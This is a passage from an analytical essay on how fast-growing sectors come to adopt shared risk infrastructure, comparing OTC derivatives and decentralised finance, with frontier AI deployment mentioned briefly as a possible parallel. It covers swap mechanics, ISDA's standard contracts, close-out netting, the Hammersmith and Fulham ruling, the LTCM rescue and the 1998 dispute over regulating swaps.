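# What makes fast-moving technology sectors adopt mature risk infrastructure: over-the-counter derivatives, decentralised finance and AI deployment

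## What is mature risk infrastructure, and which markets are compared here?

Risk infrastructure is the set of arrangements a sector shares to limit, measure, absorb and resolve failures, beyond what each firm does for itself. Banking has a good deal of it, including capital rules, supervisors, deposit insurance and a routine for closing failed banks. Young sectors tend to have little, because a product can spread within a few years while standards, reserves and supervisors take much longer to build.

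Over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives are contracts whose value depends on a price or rate, and which two parties agree privately rather than on an exchange. The market expanded rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s but stayed opaque, and policymakers lacked the information to see exposures building up, according to Avdjiev, McGuire and von Peter (2025), in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, began surveying currency trading in 1986 with data from four countries. It did not add interest-rate derivatives until 1995, and its six-monthly figures on outstanding contracts go back only to 1998.

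Decentralised finance (DeFi), in which programs on a blockchain take deposits and make loans, is a more recent case of the same lag. Frontier AI development, in which companies train and deploy the most capable general-purpose AI models, may be another. The two financial markets are useful evidence of what makes a fast-moving sector build institutions rather than continue with in-house precautions, because one has gone much further in building them than the other.

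### An interest-rate swap, and what can go wrong with it

Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at a floating rate, one that moves with the market, and fears that the rate will rise. It agrees a swap with a bank. Each year the company will pay the bank a fixed 5% on $10 million, and the bank will pay the company the floating rate on the same sum. The two sides never exchange the $10 million itself. It is the notional amount, used only to calculate their payments.

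If the floating rate is 4%, the company owes $500,000 and the bank owes $400,000, so the company pays the bank the $100,000 difference. If the floating rate rises to 7%, the bank pays the company $200,000, which covers the extra interest on the loan. Either way, the company's yearly cost is $500,000, so the swap has turned its floating-rate loan into a fixed-rate one.

Exchanges sell derivatives too, in standard sizes and with standard dates. Many customers instead go to a dealer, usually a large bank, because a dealer can match the terms to the customer's loan, trade a very large amount at one price, and write contracts that no exchange lists (Heckinger, Ruffini and Wells, 2014, *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives*). The dealer then hedges its own side, often with another dealer.

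Counterparty risk is the risk that the other party to a contract fails before paying. Suppose the bank collapses with three years of the swap left, when the going fixed rate for a new swap is 7%. To replace the swap, the company must pay another bank 7% instead of 5%. On $10 million over three years, the extra two percentage points come to a loss of $600,000, or 6% of the notional amount, before discounting the future payments. If rates had fallen instead, the company would have owed the bank money and suffered no credit loss from its failure. More generally, Ruffini and Steigerwald (2014) explain in *OTC derivatives* that the amount at risk is whatever the contract is currently worth to the surviving party.

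Margin is the usual protection. As the swap gains value for the company, the bank hands over matching collateral, called variation margin, so the company already holds about $600,000 on the day of the collapse. Initial margin is extra collateral that covers further price moves between a default and the company finding a replacement swap. Close-out netting, a second protection, ends all contracts with a failed counterparty at once and combines them into a single sum that one side owes the other. If the company owed the same bank $450,000 on another swap, netting would leave $150,000 at risk. Most dealers write their netting terms into a shared template, the ISDA Master Agreement.

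The company can't see from either device how exposed its bank is to everyone else. Large dealers all hold contracts with one another, so one default can cause losses at many of them. A clearinghouse, or central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It collects margin from each and covers a failed member's losses from a fixed sequence of resources, called the default waterfall. This concentrates the risk in one place rather than removing it, and Ruffini and Steigerwald count that concentration as both a benefit and a source of fragility.

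### A deposit and a loan in DeFi

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep synchronised. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to set rules. A decentralised finance (DeFi) protocol is a financial service run by smart contracts.

A saver might deposit $10,000 in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar each, in a lending protocol. The coins go into a shared pool, and the saver receives an interest-bearing token as a receipt. A borrower can then lock up $15,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, as collateral and borrow $10,000 from the pool without giving a name or passing a credit check. In *Towards verifiability of total value locked (TVL) in decentralized finance*, Saggese, Fröwis and colleagues (2025) call this a peer-to-pool model because the saver and the borrower deal with the pool rather than with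 each other.

The protocol has no promise to rely on, only the collateral. If the ether's value falls to $12,000, a formula may allow liquidation, which is the forced sale of collateral that no longer covers the loan by the required margin. If the value drops to $9,000 before anyone sells the ether, the sale leaves $1,000 of the loan unpaid. That $1,000 is bad debt, and the savers bear the loss unless someone has set money aside to cover it.

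Lending also depends on several things outside the lending program. An oracle, a service that reports outside data to smart contracts, has to supply the price of ether. A false price can trigger the sale of collateral behind sound loans or let someone borrow against worthless tokens. Someone also has to decide which tokens the protocol accepts as collateral and how much a borrower may draw against them. In many protocols that is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), whose token holders vote on settings, spending and contractors. The collateral may also come from another blockchain through a bridge, which locks a token on one chain and issues a claim on it on the other. If a thief empties the bridge, the claims lose their backing, and so do the loans secured by them.

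So DeFi has replaced counterparty risk with other dependencies. The company in the first example depended on one bank, while the saver here depends on the code, the oracle, the voters and perhaps a bridge, and may know little about any of them.

### How large the two markets are

*The Chicago Roller Coaster*, a chapter of the book *The Risk Controllers*, puts the notional amount of OTC derivatives at $4.45 trillion at the end of 1991 and $51 trillion at the end of 1998. The 1998 total was nearly four times that of exchange-traded derivatives. Ruffini and Steigerwald, using BIS data, give about $81 trillion for June 1999. The $30 trillion difference is too large to be plausible as six months' growth. The BIS probably counted more kinds of contract, so the figures should not be treated as one series.

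The BIS count of the total rose from $710 trillion in December 2013 to $846 trillion in mid-2025, according to the BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025). It was $844.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the market's trade body. That was 20.7% more than a year earlier, but part of the rise is an artefact, because the later figure covers more dealers and a weaker dollar raised the dollar value of contracts in other currencies.

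Notional amounts exaggerate what the parties stand to lose. At the end of 2025, the cost of replacing every outstanding contract at market prices was $22.8 trillion, or 2.7% of notional. Netting reduced this to $3.4 trillion, before counting any collateral. Notional can also grow while risk shrinks. If the company with the $10 million swap repays its loan early, the simplest way to exit the swap may be to take out a second one in the opposite direction with a different bank. The second swap removes the company's interest-rate risk, but doubles its notional to $20 million and leaves it with two counterparties that could fail. Notional is more informative for some contracts. In most currency derivatives, the parties exchange the notional sum, and in a credit default swap, which pays out if a named borrower defaults, the notional is the most the seller may have to pay.

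DeFi hardly existed before 2020 but is now a large market. Its size is usually measured by total value locked, which is calculated by multiplying the quantity of each token deposited in a protocol's smart contracts by its price and adding up the results. DefiLlama, a website that compiles these totals, showed $87.7 billion for the whole sector in early September 2026. By 30 October, the total was $83.95 billion, according to EconoTimes' *DeFi TVL Hits Lowest Since Aug. 21* (2026).

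They are also imprecise. When token prices fall, value locked falls with them, even if nobody withdraws anything. A saver can also deposit ether with one protocol, receive a token that represents it, and deposit that token with a second protocol, so a careless count includes the same ether twice. Saggese and colleagues found that estimates for Ethereum alone at the end of 2024 ranged from about $80 billion to $190 billion, depending on who counted and what they left out. They then tried to rebuild the published totals of 400 protocols from blockchain data and standard balance queries. Although the sector promotes its ledger as open for anyone to inspect, their results were in line with the published figure for only 46.5% of the protocols.

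The headline figures for OTC derivatives and DeFi measure different things, so the roughly ten-thousandfold gap between them is not a meaningful comparison of size. The OTC figure is notional value, a reference sum, most of which never changes hands. The DeFi figure is value locked, meaning assets deposited in smart contracts, and a flaw in a contract can let a thief take everything it holds.

### Five features of maturity

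A factory owner who fits sprinklers has a safeguard, which protects one firm and lasts only as long as the owner maintains it. A fire brigade with a building code and an insurance market behind it is infrastructure, because it is shared across the town, funded in advance and binding on people who would rather not take part. The difference matters most when the danger starts outside the firm. INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* (2023), which draws lessons from finance for technology companies, makes the same point: even adequate risk management inside each firm may miss risks to the whole system. A company with a swap can insist on margin, but it cannot see what its bank owes to others. A careful lending protocol can still fail because of a cross-chain bridge that someone else runs.

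The five features below make a workable test of whether such arrangements are mature, since no official test exists. Fire protection has a familiar example of each.

| Feature | Familiar example | What falls short of it |
|---|---|---|
| A common standard | Hose couplings that fit the hydrants in every town | A good coupling that fits only one town's hydrants |
| An assessor independent of those who profit from launch | A city inspector who must pass a building before tenants move in | An engineer whom the developer pays and can replace |
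| Resources set aside before a loss | An insurer's reserves, built up from premiums | A promise to raise money after the fire |
| A duty someone can enforce | A fire code under which the city can close a theatre | A public pledge to keep the exits clear |
| Failure procedures proven in real failures | A call-out plan between brigades that has put out large fires | A plan that nobody has used |

An enforceable duty can come from the state or from a private arrangement. A private contract creates one if a court will uphold it, and a clearinghouse can expel a member that breaks its rules. A sector could therefore, in principle, go a long way towards maturity without new legislation, though whether any has done so is an empirical question.

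A sector can acquire the fifth feature only by suffering failures. Drills and simulations are useful, but they test only the failures that somebody thought of. A clean record does not count towards maturity under this test, because the sector may simply have been lucky so far.

A market can also have some of these features without the others, such as an excellent common standard but no reserves, or large reserves controlled by the people who took the risks. Even all five together do not guarantee safety, because reserves can be too small and a competent inspector can miss things.

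### Three pressures, and an older theory of why organisations grow alike

Three pressures might push a sector to adopt these features: failures, mandates and professional norms. A failure is a default, theft or near-collapse that shows people what their safeguards do not cover. Mandates are requirements that a legislature, regulator or supervisor imposes. Professional norms are standards of conduct that lawyers, auditors, risk managers and other practitioners hold one another to, whoever employs them.

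In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked a related question: why do organisations in the same field come to resemble each other, even as each tries to change? *The iron cage revisited* (2000 reprint) argues that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the force making organisations alike. It describes three ways this happens. Organisations yield to coercion from governments and others they depend on. When they are unsure what to do, they imitate organisations that seem successful. They also hire people with the same professional training, who bring the same ideas of proper practice.

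Mandates fit the coercive channel fairly well, although coercion is broader. A large dealer that refuses to trade without a netting clause is coercing its customers, even if no regulator is involved. Professional norms correspond closely to the third channel. Imitation matches none of the three pressures and is better seen as one way a practice spreads once somebody has adopted it.

Failures match DiMaggio and Powell's channels of influence least closely, because a failure is an event rather than a channel. It may lead a legislature to act, firms to look for a rival to copy, or a profession to rewrite its standards, and each of these changes comes through one of the channels. But the firm may also close, and its creditors and customers absorb the loss, without any change in the rest of the sector.

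DiMaggio and Powell also had a different purpose, which was to explain why organisations become similar. They argued that organisations may converge on a practice without any evidence that it makes them work better. Twenty firms with near-identical risk policies may only have copied one another's paperwork, so the five features have to be checked separately.

This makes it hard to identify what caused a reform. A reform that follows a crash may result from the crash, or from a plan that officials or practitioners drew up years earlier but could not get adopted. The order of events alone does not show which. Cases where the pressures occurred separately are more informative. These include large failures that no mandate followed, and shared institutions that practitioners built before any law required them.

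## How did swap dealers build shared contracts before any law required them?

In the early 1980s, every swap dealer had its own contract. When two dealers traded, their lawyers had to reconcile the two forms, down to which days counted as business days. Traders rarely waited for the lawyers; they agreed a swap verbally, sent the other side a confirmation and left the contract for later, sometimes for months. Some swaps matured before the lawyers had finished the documents, according to market veterans whom ISDA (2025) interviewed for its fortieth anniversary. One of them recalled working through a 200-page telex to find out what a single swap required.

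The delay was dangerous because if one side collapsed before signing, nobody could be sure what the two had agreed. In March 1984, Tom Jasper of Salomon Brothers met counterparts from nine other firms in Palm Beach, Florida, and they set out to write a common contract. Each law firm had already written a form for its own clients and wanted that language in the shared contract. The dealers' first attempt, a merged draft, failed because it looked too much like one dealer's contract for the others to accept.

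Jeffrey Golden and Dan Cunningham, lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, then proposed the less ambitious step of writing a dictionary of terms that dealers could cite in their own contracts. It came out in May 1985 as the 26-page Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps. That month the ten firms also incorporated the International Swap Dealers Association (ISDA), which had no staff or office, partly because the copyright needed an owner.

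A full contract took two more years. Dealers in London had been drafting their own, and the two groups did not compare texts until late 1986. In 1987 ISDA published a New York law contract for dollar interest-rate swaps and a broader one for several currencies, under either New York or English law. The 1992 Master Agreement covered derivatives of every kind, so a bank could net a currency option against an interest-rate swap with the same counterparty.

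By the association's own account, the backlog began to shrink within weeks of the 1985 code. It came back as the market grew. In 1998, BIS's *Report on OTC Derivatives* found that most transactions used standard forms, but that significant numbers of master agreements and confirmations were still unsigned.

### Master agreement, schedule and confirmation

The Master Agreement is a pre-printed form that two parties sign once to govern all their later trades. They leave the printed text alone and write their choices and changes into an attached schedule. Each trade then needs only a confirmation, which gives the price, dates and notional amount. If the documents conflict, the schedule overrides the printed form and the confirmation overrides both (Feder 2017, *Market in the Remaking*). Separate booklets define the technical terms for each kind of product.

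For the company with the $10 million swap, the printed form would list the events that count as a default. The schedule might add that missing a payment on a large bank loan counts too. The confirmation would give the 5% fixed rate, the notional amount and the payment dates. If the company and the bank agreed to another swap a year later, they would need only a new confirmation.

ISDA published a separate document for collateral, the credit support annex, for New York law in 1994 and for English and Japanese law in 1995. It sets out how to calculate the exposure, which assets count as collateral and how much exposure a party will tolerate before asking for any. Suppose the swap is worth $600,000 to the company and the annex sets a threshold of $250,000. The bank then owes $350,000 of collateral, and the company still has $250,000 at risk. If the bank delivers government bonds that the annex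 counts at 98% of their market price, it must hand over about $357,000 worth. The parties could set any threshold, or sign no annex at all, until regulators began to require margin after the 2008 crisis.

ISDA revised the Master Agreement in 2002, and Feder thinks the Asian and Russian financial crises of the late 1990s influenced the changes. After receiving notice of a missed payment, a party had one business day to pay, instead of the three allowed by the 1992 form. The time allowed for getting a creditor's bankruptcy petition dismissed fell from thirty days to fifteen. The crises seem to have led to tighter terms without any regulator's involvement. Parties could still choose the older form, and some customers preferred it because it was easier on debtors.

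The dealers also needed a way to change contracts they had already signed. When the euro was about to replace 11 national currencies in 1999, lawyers feared that parties to swaps in francs or marks would try to get out of them. ISDA responded with a protocol, a set of amendments that a firm accepts by sending in one letter. The amendments then apply to all its contracts with other firms that have sent the same letter, so each pair doesn't have to negotiate separately.

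### What netting is worth when a counterparty fails

The most valuable part of the Master Agreement is close-out netting. Suppose a bank has three swaps with one counterparty, worth $10 million, minus $7 million and minus $2 million to the bank, for a total of $1 million. The counterparty then fails with no collateral posted, and its ordinary creditors recover 40% of what it owes them.

| $ million | Without netting | With netting |
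|---|---|---|
| The bank's claim on the failed firm | 10 | 1 |
| What the bank recovers at 40% | 4 | 0.4 |
| What the bank must pay in full | 9 | 0 |
| The bank's position afterwards | −5 | +0.4 |
| Loss compared with the swaps' value of +1 | 6 | 0.6 |

Without netting, the bank pays everything it owes on two swaps and collects only part of what it is due on the third. Netting leaves it with a single claim for the $1 million balance, which cuts its loss by nine-tenths on the same swaps and at the same recovery rate.

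The $5.4 million that the bank saves comes from the failed firm's other creditors. Without netting, those creditors would have gained $5 million from the three swaps, since the bank would have paid in $9 million and taken out $4 million. With netting, they pay out $0.4 million. The finance scholar Craig Pirrong, whom Feder quotes, describes derivatives counterparties as effectively having "a super-senior claim to each other's assets". Regulators have generally accepted this because netting makes it less likely that one failure will bring down another bank. That is a reasonable argument for protecting netting, but suppliers and lenders to the failed firm, who had no part in writing the contract, pay for some of the protection.

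### Why the dealers needed changes in bankruptcy law

An agreement to net does not necessarily bind a bankruptcy trustee, whose job is to recover as much as possible for all the creditors. In many countries a trustee may keep the contracts that benefit the failed firm and reject the rest. In the example, the trustee would keep the two swaps on which the bank owes money and reject the one on which the bank is owed $10 million. Lawyers call this cherry-picking, and it produces the $6 million loss.

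ISDA's drafters tried to prevent it by stating that the Master Agreement and all the confirmations under it form a single agreement, which a trustee must accept or reject as a whole. Whether that works depends on the insolvency law that applies to the failed firm, which may override the law the parties chose for their contract. A bank with counterparties in twenty countries therefore has to check the insolvency law in each one before it can rely on its net figures.

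The association addressed these country by country. By 1990 it had legal opinions on whether netting was enforceable in nine countries. Where the law was unclear or unfavourable, it lobbied for changes, and in 1996 it published a Model Netting Act for legislatures to adapt. Mark Brickell, then its chairman, was in the White House Rose Garden when President George H. W. Bush signed the first American netting legislation.

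Japan took longer. Its banks used a domestic form that had no close-out netting, and two local advocates, the lawyer Akihiro Wani and the banker Akira Watanabe, worked through several drafts of a legal opinion before the legislature acted in 1998. The Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, which held a large portfolio of swaps, collapsed the same year. ISDA counts the episode as proof of the Master Agreement's value. The agreement helped because it let counterparties waive their right to end contracts after a default, and the bank's counterparties did so, which kept its swaps in force. The government also nationalised the bank, so the case hardly tested whether netting would hold up in a liquidation.

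National courts make the final decision on what the form means. Biggins, in *‘Targeted Touchdown’ and ‘Partial Liftoff’*, describes how ISDA has tried to steer disputes towards judges in England and New York, whom the industry regards as friendly to derivatives. Judges in the two places have disagreed about a clause that lets a party withhold payments while the other side is in default. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, a New York bankruptcy court ruled that one of its counterparties could not use the clause to justify withholding payments for about a year. In 2012 the English Court of Appeal held that a party could withhold payment for as long as the default continued, potentially for ever.

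### The Hammersmith and Fulham ruling

In January 1991 the dealers learned that a swap could fail because one party had no legal power to make it. Banks had traded interest-rate swaps with British local councils, including Hammersmith and Fulham in London, whose auditor challenged the council's right to make them. The House of Lords sided with the auditor in *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham London Borough Council and Others* (1991). The banks had argued that managing interest costs was incidental to borrowing, which councils could lawfully do. According to Maitland Chambers' *Hazell v Hammersmith & Fulham LBC (1991)*, the judges found that the statutory rules on council borrowing were inconsistent with any such incidental power.

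The swaps were therefore void, however carefully the lawyers had drafted them. Lord Templeman, who gave the leading judgment, said banks and councils had about 400 open swaps. By the end of October 1991, 203 court actions were under way, according to *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham LBC*, a history of the case. Ministers told Parliament they had received several proposals for a law that would let councils pay (Hansard, 1991), but the banks were still suing years later. One of them, Kleinwort Benson, was a founding member of ISDA. Its claim to recover money it had paid to councils under void swaps reached the House of Lords in 1998.

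These contracts would have been void even with better standard terms, because no wording can give a council powers that Parliament has withheld. The move to standard contracts was already six years old when the court ruled, but the ruling probably strengthened the case for completing it. Until then, a dealer could think of legal risk as bad drafting in a particular deal. The ruling cancelled a whole class of trades in one day, and no bank could have prevented that alone. It costs much less for an association to investigate once who may legally trade, and which courts will enforce the contracts, than for each member to do so separately.

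### Why self-interest went so far

Dealers had good reason to use ISDA's forms even though no law required them to. They hedged their customers' swaps with one another, so a legal flaw in either a swap or its hedge could leave a dealer with a loss on the other. Each dealer therefore benefited from its rivals' sound contracts as well as its own.

A common form also becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. Ten dealers make 45 possible pairs, while ISDA's 86 members in 1987 made 3,655. Without a shared form, each pair would have had two house contracts to reconcile. One legal opinion on a standard form serves everyone who uses it. Carolyn Jackson, ISDA's first chief executive, considered the netting and collateral opinions one of the main reasons it has lasted.

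Dealers gave up little that they cared about by adopting the form. They still competed over prices and products, and could change almost any term in the schedule. Golden has stressed that ISDA never tried to standardise behaviour. The contracts governed what happened after a default, but did not limit how much risk a dealer could take beforehand. Dealers would have lost business under a shared limit on risk, so the success of the contracts is weak evidence that they would have agreed to one.

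Self-interest did not persuade every firm to use standard terms. Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 agreement, recalled that many found the idea alien until capital rules changed their minds. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, had agreed in 1988 that banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. At the end of 1995 it began to recognise netting in that calculation. If the rules treated the exposure in the example like an ordinary company loan, the bank would need $800,000 of capital against a gross claim of $10 million, but only $80,000 against a net claim of $1 million. The real formulas were more complicated and the saving was usually smaller, but only banks with enforceable netting agreements could get it.

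So private interest was enough to produce the standard contract and persuade the largest dealers to use it. Public rules then helped it spread, and the netting statutes made it dependable. Regulators rewarded an existing practice, which is much easier than designing and imposing a new one.

### Lawyers and back offices

Professional habits also mattered, although at first they hindered agreement. The lawyers who fought over forms in 1984 were often defending the contract they knew best. Dealers had told them not to change a word of it, in case that stopped it working. Once a common text existed, the same caution helped to preserve it.

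The anthropologist Annelise Riles studied this kind of work during about ten years of fieldwork in Japan's derivatives market and described it in *Collateral Knowledge* (2011). Riles focused on the lawyers and back-office staff who handled collateral and its documents rather than on the traders, and argued that their routine techniques govern the market alongside the laws and policies that get more attention. Clerks who insist on a signed annex before releasing collateral are enforcing a standard.

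People also carried the standard from one employer to another. Robert Pickel worked on swaps at Cravath and later became ISDA's chief executive. Rick Grove went from Cravath to a trading desk at the French bank Paribas and then to the same post at ISDA. This resembles the professional channel that DiMaggio and Powell described.

Biggins, citing Riles, notes that the market's members rarely sued one another, given its size. That fits the idea that shared habits settled most disputes, but there are other explanations. Dealers who traded with one another every day had commercial reasons not to sue. The drafters had also designed the contract to avoid litigation by having the parties ask leading dealers, rather than a judge, to price a terminated swap. Few large dealers had failed before 2008, and lawsuits became noticeably more common after Lehman failed.

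### The Group of Thirty's recommendations

By the early 1990s, regulators were worried about how large the market had become. Gerald Corrigan, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and chaired the Basel Committee, voiced concern early in 1992, and several official and private studies followed, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Supervision of Banks' Derivative Activities* (1993). The most influential was *Derivatives: Practices and Principles*, published in July 1993 by the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, central bankers and economists.

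The study made 24 recommendations, 20 of them for dealers and their customers. Under these, senior management should decide how far the firm would go into derivatives. Firms should value their positions at market prices, measure how much they could lose in bad conditions and assess the credit risk of their counterparties. They should also reduce that risk by using master agreements with close-out netting more widely (Johansson, 2012, *Financial regulation after 1988*). The other four were for regulators and avoided the most disputed questions. Paul Volcker, the group's chairman and a former head of the Federal Reserve, wrote in the foreword that the study deliberately stayed out of the regulators' domain (American Banker, *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market study says*).

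The people who set the study's standards came largely from the firms that would have to meet them. Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, co-chaired the steering committee. Patrick de Saint-Aignan, a former chairman of ISDA, helped to lead the work and negotiate the wording of Volcker's foreword. *Regulating Derivatives*, by Culp and Mackay, discloses that Robert Mackay, the project director, was advising ISDA's board soon after the study. These ties don't make the recommendations bad, and a bank supervisor was still praising them as a solid template five years after the study.

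Many firms changed their practices. By December 1994, 54% of institutions were testing how risky their derivatives portfolios were, and another 39% said they would start within a year, according to American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry*. These figures do not show how demanding the tests were, or whether managers acted on the results. The General Accounting Office, which audited the federal government for Congress, agreed that risk management had improved but found no regulatory mechanism to compel every major dealer to do the same.

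The recommendations also had a political effect. Tsingou (2003), in *Transnational policy communities and financial governance*, argues that regulators' acceptance of the study helped the industry resist much stricter rules after several well-publicised losses. Mackay made a similar point in 1998, two months before the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, crediting the industry's quick response with easing policymakers' concerns. Firms may well have improved their controls because their risk managers thought it right, but they also faced the threat of regulation, and the evidence does not separate the two motives. If the threat mattered, it contributed to the voluntary standard's success even though no mandate followed.

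### What the contracts left undone

Close-out netting works only between two parties, but debts in a dealer market can form a circle. Suppose dealer A owes dealer B $10 million, B owes dealer C the same, and C owes A the same. The debts cancel out across the three firms, but no two firms owe each other, so close-out netting can't reduce them. If A fails and its creditors recover 40%, B loses $6 million and still owes C the full $10 million, while C still has to pay A's trustee in full.

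No shared fund existed to cover B's loss. Each dealer had its own capital and whatever collateral it had negotiated. The BIS study group found in 1998 that dealers settled the vast majority of trades directly with each other rather than through a clearinghouse. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) reported that fifteen closely linked firms handled most OTC derivatives activity in the United States, and warned that the sudden failure of one could force the government to step in.

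C would also have had trouble seeing the danger coming. GAO judged the rules for reporting derivatives inadequate, so C could have learned little from company accounts about what A owed B. Regulators were not much better informed. Some of the largest dealers, which were affiliates of securities firms and insurance companies, had no federal supervisor, so nobody had the information to add up exposures across the whole market.

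## Why did losses and warnings before 2008 not bring central clearing?

A clearinghouse could have cancelled the circle of debts that close-out netting left in place. If dealers A, B and C had cleared their trades, each would have owed the clearinghouse $10 million and been owed the same amount by it, so A's failure would have cost the other two nothing. Futures exchanges already used clearinghouses. But no major financial centre required central clearing for swaps until after the 2008 crisis, even though customers had lost billions of dollars in 1994 and the near-collapse of a hedge fund had alarmed the largest dealers in 1998.

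### Customers' losses in 1994

American interest rates rose sharply in 1994 and caused unexpected losses for many of the dealers' customers. Orange County, California, went bankrupt that December after its treasurer lost about $1.7 billion by borrowing heavily to buy securities that fell in value as rates rose. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble lost about $157 million on swaps with Bankers Trust. The larger swap slightly reduced the company's borrowing costs as long as rates stayed low, but multiplied its payments if they rose.

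In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1998), Born, who led the US futures regulator (CFTC), told senators that after the losses, an affiliate of Bankers Trust had faced fraud charges over its derivatives sales and Merrill Lynch had agreed to pay Orange County $400 million. By 1997 congressional auditors had counted 360 customer losses, 58% of which reportedly raised concerns about how dealers had sold the product.

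Clearing would not have helped customers such as Procter & Gamble. Bankers Trust was able to pay, and Procter & Gamble objected to how much it owed the bank on a contract it said the bank had misrepresented. A clearinghouse would have collected the same money sooner. The argument after 1994 was therefore about sales conduct and disclosure. Six large securities firms formed the Derivatives Policy Group and in March 1995 published voluntary standards for their controls, reports to regulators and dealings with customers.

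### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) came much closer to the kind of failure that clearinghouses are meant to contain. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy people and institutions, and bet mainly that gaps between the prices of related assets would narrow. It earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996, according to *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. At the end of August 1998, it had over $125 billion of assets, swaps with a notional amount of more than $750 billion, and about fifty derivatives counterparties.

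The Working Group, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, put the fund's leverage at more than 25 to 1, based on the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January. On 17 August Russia stopped paying some of its debts, investors rushed into the safest assets, and the price gaps widened in many markets at once. By the end of the month the fund had only $2.3 billion of capital left, which puts its leverage at more than 50 to 1.

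LTCM could not sell its positions without pushing prices further against itself, and its counterparties were demanding all the collateral they could get. On 23 September, fourteen of the firms that had lent to it or traded with it agreed to invest about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the meetings and urged the firms to find a solution, but contributed no money. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties would have lost between $3 billion and $5 billion without the deal.

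The fund's dealers were sophisticated and had ISDA contracts, and most of them held variation margin, but they generally lacked enough initial margin. Suppose a swap was worth $20 million to a dealer that held $20 million of the fund's collateral. If the fund had failed, that dealer would have sought a replacement swap at the same time as dozens of others. If the replacement had cost $32 million, the dealer would have been $12 million short. Dealers had accepted too little initial margin partly because they wanted the fund's business and admired its founders, and none of them could see its total positions.

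A clearinghouse would have required initial margin from everyone and seen more of LTCM's swaps than any single dealer could, though its view would still have been partial. LTCM also held more than $500 billion of contracts on futures exchanges, where clearinghouses did collect margin, and those margin requirements had not stopped the fund from growing so large.

The Working Group made eight recommendations in April 1999, none of which was to clear swaps. It wanted hedge funds to disclose more, dealers to manage counterparty risk better, and Congress to strengthen the law on netting. It left the amount of margin to the parties, arguing that the strain of finding cash every day could outweigh the benefit for a very creditworthy firm. It said further measures might be worth considering if indirect regulation did not curb leverage, but recommended none. This restraint was probably easier to defend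 because creditors had paid for the rescue. Congressional auditors were less satisfied, finding in *Long-Term Capital Management* that regulators still watched individual firms and markets and had failed to address the links between them.

In January 1999 twelve large banks and securities firms set up the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group to write the industry's own response. Its leaders were Gerald Corrigan of Goldman Sachs, formerly of the New York Fed, and Stephen Thieke of J.P. Morgan. In its report that June, the group advised dealers to get more information from their clients and to estimate what positions would be worth in a forced sale.

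Dealers took much more collateral after LTCM's near-failure. The amount posted against OTC derivatives rose more than sixfold, from $200 billion in 2000 to over $1.3 trillion at the end of 2005, according to Khan (2007), in *Developments in Processing Over-the-Counter Derivatives*. The market's notional amount was growing by about 20% a year, or roughly two and a half times over five years. The near-failure is a plausible cause of the rise in collateral, though lower capital requirements for collateralised trades also gave banks a reason to take it. Dealers improved the existing protection between pairs of firms but did not build protection shared across the market.

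### Brooksley Born's questions

American law impeded clearing. The Commodity Exchange Act generally made it illegal to trade futures outside a regulated exchange without an exemption. Swaps resembled futures, so in 1993 the CFTC exempted them, on conditions including that their economic terms were not standardised and that each side took the other's creditworthiness into account. A clearinghouse makes the other side's creditworthiness irrelevant, so a cleared swap fell outside the exemption.

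By 1998 the London Clearing House had asked the CFTC for permission to clear swaps, and other organisations were working on similar services. That May, four months before the LTCM rescue, the CFTC under Born published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), a list of questions for public comment on clearing, dealers' capital, sales practices, record-keeping and reporting. The CFTC said that it had "no preconceived result in mind", that the exemptions remained in force, and that any new restrictions would apply only to future contracts.

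Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt objected at once. In a statement (Treasury Office of Public Affairs, 1998), they expressed "grave concerns", questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction and warned of legal uncertainty. The legal worry was real, because if the regulator suggested that standardised swaps might be futures, a firm losing money on a swap could argue in court that the contract had been illegal from the start. The House of Lords had recently voided banks' swaps with British councils, and the American market was far larger.

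Born replied that the uncertainty already existed, whether or not anybody asked about it, because swaps had become more standardised since 1993 and some might no longer meet the conditions. She quoted Greenspan, who had said in May that nobody would know how vulnerable the market was "until we have it really tested". The Treasury wanted a law to stop the CFTC from acting, even in an emergency, while the Working Group studied the matter. Born pointed out that the Working Group had no budget or staff.

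The objectors were right that old contracts needed protection, but their remedy went much further than that required. Congress could have confirmed every existing swap and still let the CFTC write rules for new ones. Instead, in October 1998, a few weeks after the LTCM rescue, it barred the agency for about six months from making new swap rules. Born left office the following year. In November 1999 the Working Group, which now included a new CFTC chairman, unanimously recommended taking most swaps between large or sophisticated parties out of the Commodity Exchange Act. Congress did so in December 2000 with the Commodity Futures Modernization Act.

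Born's agency asked whether to allow swap clearing under oversight, but did not propose requiring it. The 2000 Act then allowed it and created a category of regulated clearinghouses. This episode is often described as the lost chance to make derivatives safe, which overstates what was lost on clearing. The larger loss was of a regulator with authority over the market. Supervisors could still examine the banks and securities firms that acted as dealers, but no American agency could now order the market as a whole to report its trades, post margin or clear.

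### Did the 2000 Act let speculation off the leash?

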